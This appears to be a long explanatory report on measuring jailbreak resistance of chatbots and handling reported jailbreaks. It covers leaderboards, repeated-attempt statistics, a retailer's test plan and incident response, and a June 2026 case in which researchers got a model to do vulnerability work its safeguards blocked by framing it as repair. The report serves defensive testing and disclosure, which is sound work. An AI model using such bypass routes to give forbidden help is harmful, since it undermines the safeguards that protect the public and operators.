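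Shah has a point, since the leaderboard counts jailbreaks without measuring the harm they could do. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. One study Gleave cited found that jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%, whereas later work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models. But differences in severity can't explain why one pair of models had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and the other had none.

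### Measurements from November and December 2026

Newer models have since replaced several of those that FAR.AI tested. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched a public tracker on December 1, 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. These are its results for three models from November:

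| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. OpenAI's models did better than Google's here too, but by a much smaller margin than in FAR.AI's test. Google may have improved its safeguards since Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests also measure different things, because an attack that works on only a few requests raises Gray Swan's percentage but doesn't count as universal in FAR.AI's test.

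Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index. It combines five evaluations of 56 models, and one of the five uses common jailbreak techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction and child abuse. Each model gets harmful and harmless requests of the same type. Its score is a weighted average of how often it refuses the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones, with refusing harmful requests weighted more heavily.

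The weight given to refusing harmful requests can decide which model ranks first. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. If refusals count double, B has the higher weighted average, 91.7 against 88.7. If they count four times as much, A leads with 92.4 against 91.0. The retailer would probably prefer B for a support chatbot, provided its own checks catch the harmful requests that B fails to refuse.

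### Why rankings disagree

The security vendor F5 Labs ranks Grok 4.7 third in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, while Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's test. Grok may have improved between the two versions, but differences in test design could also explain the gap.

| Test | Attacker | What counts | Harmless requests in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI leaderboard | Fixed attacks, some designed by an expert | Success on 75% of a domain | No |
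| Gray Swan tracker, weapons tests | Attacks from competitions | Success in one attempt | No |
| Artificial Analysis index | Plain requests and common techniques | Refusals and useful answers | Yes |

The tests also cover different parts of the service. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, so its tests can include the developers' classifiers. It runs open-weight models without classifiers, because an attacker who downloads a model can leave them out. An operator that adds classifiers to an open-weight model may therefore have a safer chatbot than the model's score suggests.

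A model can pass FAR.AI's test and still help a persistent person once. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that its testers created viable attack plans with these platforms. They needed less than 12 hours for each platform, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO needed only one plan from each platform, while FAR.AI's test looks for a method that works on three-quarters of requests. GAO also probably tested earlier versions of some models.

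The most useful ranking for the retailer is the one whose test most resembles its own service. None of these tests covers unauthorised refunds or insults to shoppers. FAR.AI also let models write at least 8,192 tokens, while the retailer's chatbot stops at 1,000 per answer, so an attacker would find it harder to get long instructions from it.

### From one attempt to twenty

A low chance per attempt adds up over many attempts, as with OpenAI's refusal rates. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

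1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Applied to Gray Swan's chemical results, this gives:

| Attempts | Gemini 4 Neon (5.7%) | GPT-6.2 Astra (1.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 25% | 7% |
| 20 | 69% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 76% |

The assumption that attempts are independent is as doubtful here as it was for OpenAI's test, and without it the chance of a successful jailbreak can be higher or lower. Suppose a tenth of the forbidden requests succeed 57% of the time and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 5.7%, but 20 attempts at a randomly chosen request have only a 10% chance of at least one success. An attacker who knows which requests can succeed has an 82% chance after two attempts. An attacker who learns from refusals also does better on later attempts than on earlier ones.

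Success at jailbreaking can vary widely between people. In a competition Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of about 1,260 per person, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break, yet only 1,179 participants (26%) got any. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, so skill probably mattered too.

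Limiting repeated attempts should therefore stop many casual attackers. The retailer could pause an account for an hour after five refused or blocked messages. Based on the table, this would reduce the chance of a successful jailbreak from 69% to 25% for someone who would otherwise make 20 attempts. A customer who keeps rewording a harmless question that was wrongly refused or blocked would also reach the limit, so the pause message needs the same link to a person as a refusal.

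Such a limit is much less effective against a skilled attacker. Using four accounts brings the total back to 20 attempts. Gleave suggests that providers require a minimum deposit, because banned accounts can be replaced cheaply through resellers. A shop can't ask for a deposit before answering a question about a parcel, but it could give more attempts to customers who have bought something.

An attacker can also practise on another service that rents the same model, then use the finished jailbreak in their first attempt on the retailer's chatbot. Practice on a different model can also help. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reported that 15% to 50% of attacks on AI agents also worked on other models.

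### A test plan for the retailer

The retailer can leave testing with weapons requests to its provider and specialist testers, because its own staff could not judge the answers and might produce dangerous text by accident. Staff should instead write roughly 100 requests for things the shop itself forbids, such as insults, false promises of refunds and free programming help, in every language the chatbot supports. They also need 3,000 ordinary questions, including awkward ones about weedkiller or cleaning products.

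| When | What to run | When to hold or reverse the change |
|---|---|---|
| Every change of model, prompt or checks | The 100 forbidden requests, ten times each, and the 3,000 ordinary questions | A serious break, or a clear rise in breaks or wrongly blocked questions |
| First release and every change of model | A week of authorised red-teaming by people who adapt their attacks | A serious break that the testers can repeat |
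| Every week after release | The same fixed tests | The same results as for a change |
| All year | A bug bounty | A confirmed serious break |

A fixed test of 4,000 requests costs about $11 at 0.28 cents per request, so the retailer can afford to run it weekly. Repeating the test matters because a provider may update a model without telling its customers.

Cisco advises companies to hold back a release if results get worse on the most effective kinds of attack. The retailer needs enough attempts to tell a real decline from chance. If successful jailbreaks rise from 3 to 6 in 150 attempts, a change at least that large would happen by chance about one time in three. If they rise from 12 to 24 in 600, it would happen about one time in 25. Repeated attempts at the same request tend to give similar results, so chance differences are somewhat more likely than these figures.

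An automated grader can sort the answers, but people should read every answer it flags as a break. If 1% of answers were really breaks, a grader with FAR.AI's error rates would flag about 3%, and most of those would be false alarms. Staff should also read a few hundred of the answers that passed, because any breaks the grader missed would be among the passed answers.

People who did not build the chatbot should red-team it. They need a private copy with made-up orders, and written permission from both the retailer and its provider, because the provider's monitoring might otherwise restrict the retailer's account. They should attack the complete service first, then repeat their best attempts with the retailer's own checks switched off. This can reveal a weak model behind a strong filter, a fault like the one SecureBio found in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

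A bug bounty brings in many more testers. The retailer should say which results it pays for, give participants access to the private copy and promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. It can pay small amounts for embarrassing answers and much more for a repeatable way to trigger a refund. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants in a competition run with the UK's AI Security Institute found 62,000 breaks in 22 models for $171,800 in prizes. That is less than $3 per break, although many were probably similar. If the reward is low, a bounty that finds no breaks is weak evidence that the chatbot is secure, because the most capable people may not have taken part.

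### Signs that a good score misleads

A small test can easily produce a perfect score. If the retailer sees no successful jailbreaks in 50 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 6%. Likewise, if the chatbot wrongly blocks none of the 3,000 ordinary questions, the true false-positive rate could still be 0.1%, or about 1,000 blocked requests a day.

If the chatbot's results on the retailer's fixed test keep improving but red-teamers still break it as quickly as before, the developers have probably adjusted the prompt to the test requests. Replacing a quarter of the requests every few months, and keeping some that the developers never see, makes this easier to notice.

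A sudden improvement in test results can come from a technical fault. If the model times out, or an answer reaches the token limit before the harmful part, a careless grader may count the attempt as a refusal. The retailer should record these errors separately from refusals and repeat the attempts. It should also log which model wrote each answer, in case the provider sent some requests to a weaker model.

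If a chatbot goes from refusing 95% of harmful requests to refusing 99%, but from answering 99% of ordinary questions to answering 90%, it has mainly become more cautious. The retailer would turn away an extra 90,000 harmless requests a day.

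## Responding to a reported jailbreak

Even a well-tested chatbot will eventually produce something forbidden. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. An operator therefore needs a routine for handling jailbreak reports from customers, researchers or journalists. Staff have to receive the report, reproduce the jailbreak, compare the result with what other tools already allow, rate it, contain it, fix it, retest and inform the people affected.

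The harm continues if operators react too slowly to a reported jailbreak, but switching off too much cuts customers off from the service, as a denial-of-service attack would.

### Checking whether the report is true and new

Suppose a researcher writes to the retailer at 5 p.m. on a Friday that the support chatbot has refunded $60 for an order that never existed. If the message goes to the general customer service inbox, it may wait until Monday. The retailer needs a separate address for these reports and someone on call who has permission to switch off the chatbot's tools. That person should reply the same evening, because a researcher who hears nothing may publish the method to force a fix. The reply should ask for the exact messages, the time and the account, so that engineers can find the conversation in the logs.

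Staff then try the same messages on the private copy of the chatbot, which needs the same model, prompt and checks as the live service. A few failures are not enough to close the case. If the method works one time in ten, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time, while thirty will all fail only 4% of the time. Staff should check the payment records as well as the replies, because the chatbot may have announced a refund that the payment system never made, in which case the shop has not yet lost any money.

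A researcher may also announce a jailbreak and withhold the method. This keeps the method from criminals, but it also means the operator can't reproduce the jailbreak. The retailer can still search its logs for the researcher's account and for refunds without a matching order. If it finds nothing, the claim remains unconfirmed.

People can agree on what a chatbot wrote but disagree on whether it was a jailbreak. When Pliny the Liberator said in June 2026 that he had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. In its view, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and the separate classifiers still worked. That definition suits a developer worried about catastrophes, but it would exclude everything on the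 retailer's list of forbidden behaviour, including the $60 refund.

The next step is to compare what the jailbreak produced with what other tools already offer. If someone gets the support chatbot to write a school essay, they gain nothing they couldn't get from a free chatbot, and the shop loses a fraction of a cent. But no other tool can pay out the shop's money, and an insult does more damage when it appears under the shop's name. The comparison is therefore a good way to judge danger to the public, but it is a poor guide to the shop's own losses.

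### Rating, containing and fixing it

The retailer can rate jailbreaks by their consequences and decide the first response in advance:

| What the jailbreak achieves | Rating | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Free essays, rude replies | Low | Fix with the next planned change |
| False promises about vouchers or returns | Medium | Fix within a day and review the promises already made |
| Refunds, or other customers' orders | High | Switch off the tool within the hour |
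| Detailed help with weapons or serious crime | Critical | Tell the provider at once and restrict who can read the text |

Someone in the organization who did not build the chatbot should rate the severity of a reported jailbreak, because the builders have a reason to rate it too low and a researcher hoping for a bounty may rate it too high.

Containment works best when it is narrow. If 2% of the retailer's requests concern refunds, switching off the refund tool for an hour sends about 830 requests to staff, while switching off the whole chatbot turns away about 42,000. Blocking only the researcher's account would not be enough, because other people may know the method. Staff should save the relevant logs before switching anything off, since the retailer deletes ordinary conversations after a short time.

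The quickest fix is often to filter the reported wording, but an attacker can then rephrase the request, and the filter will also block some real customers. A better fix for the $60 refund is to have the payment system check that the order exists, which works however the attacker phrases the request. There is no such check outside the model for rude replies, so the retailer has to change the prompt or its filters and accept some errors.

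Retesting should include a few hundred attempts with the original messages and variations on them, as well as the 3,000 ordinary questions from the retailer's regular tests. A team that repeats only the original messages may approve a fix that a small rewording defeats. The researcher who found the jailbreak is well placed to look for such rewordings, so the retailer should invite them to try before closing the case.

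### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The jailbreak report with the most serious consequences so far concerned the developer's safeguards, which no operator could have fixed. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for, and the US government learned of their report.

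| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The government orders Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5's return for a group of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could not comply by blocking only them. Its other models stayed available.

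Customers had very little warning. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Willison describes running a script that messaged the model about once a minute. The script began to fail at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order, with an error message that recommended the older Claude Opus 4.8.

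The Fable 5 suspension lasted 19 days, from June 12 to July 1, or about 5% of a year. A commitment to 99.9% availability allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. DeepSeek's long outage in March 2026 lasted a little over seven hours, so the suspension was more than 60 times as long. None of the floods of traffic described earlier caused a disruption close to that length.

If the retailer's chatbot had run on Fable 5, about 19 million requests would have needed another model. If the retailer had already tested its prompt and checks on Opus 4.8, it could have switched that evening. Otherwise, it would have had to run an untested chatbot over the weekend or go without one.

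Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't measure how the classifier handles new ones. Even with that technique, where just under 1% of attempts succeed, repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of getting through, so Anthropic's point about vague answers matters as much as the percentage. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more.

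### What the government and Anthropic disagreed about

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side in a post on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the government acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the order as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

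Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that withdrawing a model over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases, because every company's safeguards have similar gaps. This is a strong argument against a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall, but a weaker one against the rule Sacks described, under which a company can keep its model online if it fixes the flaw. Both accounts could be largely true if Amodei heard a spoken warning, judged the finding minor and declined to act on it.

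Amazon's role is less clear because much of the information about it comes from unnamed sources. Someone close to the White House told the news outlet Semafor that Amazon had raised the alarm and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration. Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, did not confirm the details. Another source told Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the order, a better classifier on Fable 5 would have addressed only part of the government's concern.

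The most informative outside assessment came from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic showed her the jailbreak report, and she said the company was not paying her. According to passages Willison quotes, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, in several manual steps.

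Moussouris considered this normal defensive work and argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The extra false positives in coding after the fix are consistent with her argument. Her view also helps explain why people described the same output so differently. A script that checks whether a repair works may have to attempt the original attack, so an official can call it an exploit even if a defender calls it a test.

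Anthropic later tested other models, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned exploit code.

This is good evidence that the output in the report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the method, because flaws that ordinary models can find are too easy to show how much the method could get Mythos to do. Anthropic said that the method exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, but it has not published a direct test, which would apply the method to flaws that only Mythos can find. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of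 the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

The episode changed what the government expects from developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Late in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but chose not to publish it. The retailer therefore can't look up what kind of report would lead to another suspension, which is a good reason to keep a second model ready.

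### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe the jailbreak was. Ordinary software security has one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. After the suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

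The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score | What gives a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts | The attacker could already do the same with existing tools |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work | Turning it into an attack takes great effort and skill with language models |
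| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The first two axes describe what the attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. The rater adds up the scores and converts the total to a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. If each were three times as serious, a level 4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a level 1.

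A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0, whatever its other scores would have been. In all other cases, raters may raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging component that a vast number of programs used. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the rating is 0. The model's output is essentially the same, but attackers now have other ways to get it, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

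A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. It can rise as well as fall, because a secret technique becomes much easier to find once someone posts it. An operator that rates a report as low should reassess it if the technique appears online.

By Anthropic's own tests, the June jailbreak would score 0. That may be the right result, but a company in a dispute with the government wrote the scale, and the disputed finding hardly counts under it. Even if the government had accepted the scale beforehand, it would still have had to decide whether to trust Anthropic's comparison with other models.

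### Objections to the scale

The zero rule has a weakness when several companies' models improve together. If two companies' models can give dangerous help once jailbroken, each company can cite the other's model as an existing tool and rate its own jailbreak 0. The draft could avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model only with tools that give the same help without a jailbreak. Anthropic made a similar comparison in June, when it said other public models had found the flaws without a bypass.

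Adding up the scores can also give a well-known jailbreak that helps only slightly the same total as a secret one that helps experts a great deal. Raters can raise the secret jailbreak's score by hand, but then the result depends on their judgment again. Secrecy may also lower a rating too far, since someone else can find the same jailbreak independently.

Resilient Cyber criticises the scale for leaving out where the model runs. The same jailbreak matters much less in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's servers. CVSS has a similar gap, and the article cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a method that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw and how exposed the system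 is. For the retailer, this means combining a developer's rating with its own table of consequences.

The same article questions whether companies should own the scale that rates their products. It favors OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers a wider range of flaws and had reached version 0.8. The article's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are all founding members of that project, so using its system would reduce the companies' influence without removing it.

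0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on models from many companies. On Anthropic's scale, the same fact could lower the score if raters count those other models as existing tools. Because the two scales use different factors, the same jailbreak could get a high rating on one and a low rating on the other.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The Forum's sponsorship brings in more companies, since its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But all six have products that the system would rate, and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, is not a member.

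### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A rating system is useful only if reports reach the people who can act on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers offered a real route. Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the research programme MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI described these arrangements in August 2026:

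| Company | Route | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty | Acceptance, a non-disclosure agreement, and no publication without consent even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open programme on the platform HackerOne | No payment or non-disclosure agreement; publication after agreeing the timing |
| OpenAI, weapons | Bounty | Acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers and findings |
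| Google DeepMind | Feedback button or legal form in the product | No way to describe the method and no promise of a reply |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Its bounty excludes problems with the model |
| Meta | None for jailbreaks | Its programme covers other security flaws |

Anthropic's two programmes differ most in openness. The cyber programme lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other companies too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of the pressure after the suspension, since weapons jailbreaks are at least as dangerous and still fall under the stricter terms. Another possible reason for the difference is that a leaked weapons jailbreak could do irreversible harm before Anthropic fixes it. But an agreement that ended some months after the fix would also protect against that, and older practice in software security worked this way.

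When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a researcher who has signed one company's permanent secrecy agreement may not know whether it allows them to warn the others. Some researchers avoid this problem by refusing to sign and instead publishing the method on X, where criminals can read it before any company has blocked it.

Google has said that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixing them takes lengthy work in several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's fix in June, which took less than three weeks, supports their argument, but only for one technique. Even when a fix takes much longer, the developer benefits from knowing about the problem.

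Barton-Cooper also describes emailing SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply, but one case doesn't show how the company treats reports in general. The article's suggestion that companies ignore reports because a written record could help people sue them is even more speculative. Its account of the bounty terms is the best supported part because it quotes them directly.

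The two authors want companies to publish their rating criteria, accept reports all year and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, rate them, warn every affected company at once and publish how long fixes take. Software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre, although companies don't have to take part.

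The retailer can avoid most of these complaints by publishing a short web page on reporting jailbreaks. On that page, it should give an address for reports, promise a reply within one working day and allow publication after 60 days or once the fix is live, whichever comes first. If a report concerns the model's own safeguards, the retailer should forward it to the provider and tell the researcher. The retailer's contract with the provider should name a contact for these reports, because general support staff may treat a weapons jailbreak as an ordinary complaint.

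### Legal duties to report

Existing laws mostly require companies to report harm, so they will often have no legal duty to report a jailbreak that a researcher finds and keeps private. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a mass-casualty attack that a model helped with.

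The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework based mainly on this code and partly on SB 53. Developers can adapt it, but METR warns that it may not fully comply with either.

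Anthropic has promised the US government more than these laws require. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks even if nobody has suffered harm, and share new safeguards for the government to test. A team will watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and for the most severe jailbreaks it will begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

Data protection law applies to the retailer, but SB 53 and the EU's rules for model providers don't, because the retailer is not a developer. If a jailbreak shows one European customer's order to another, the retailer normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the affected customers if the risk to them is high. US states have their own breach laws, whose deadlines and definitions vary.

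Weekends count toward these deadlines. If staff confirm such a leak at 8 p.m. on Friday, the European deadline is 8 p.m. on Monday. The person on call therefore needs the phone number of the shop's privacy lawyer as well as permission to switch off the refund tool.
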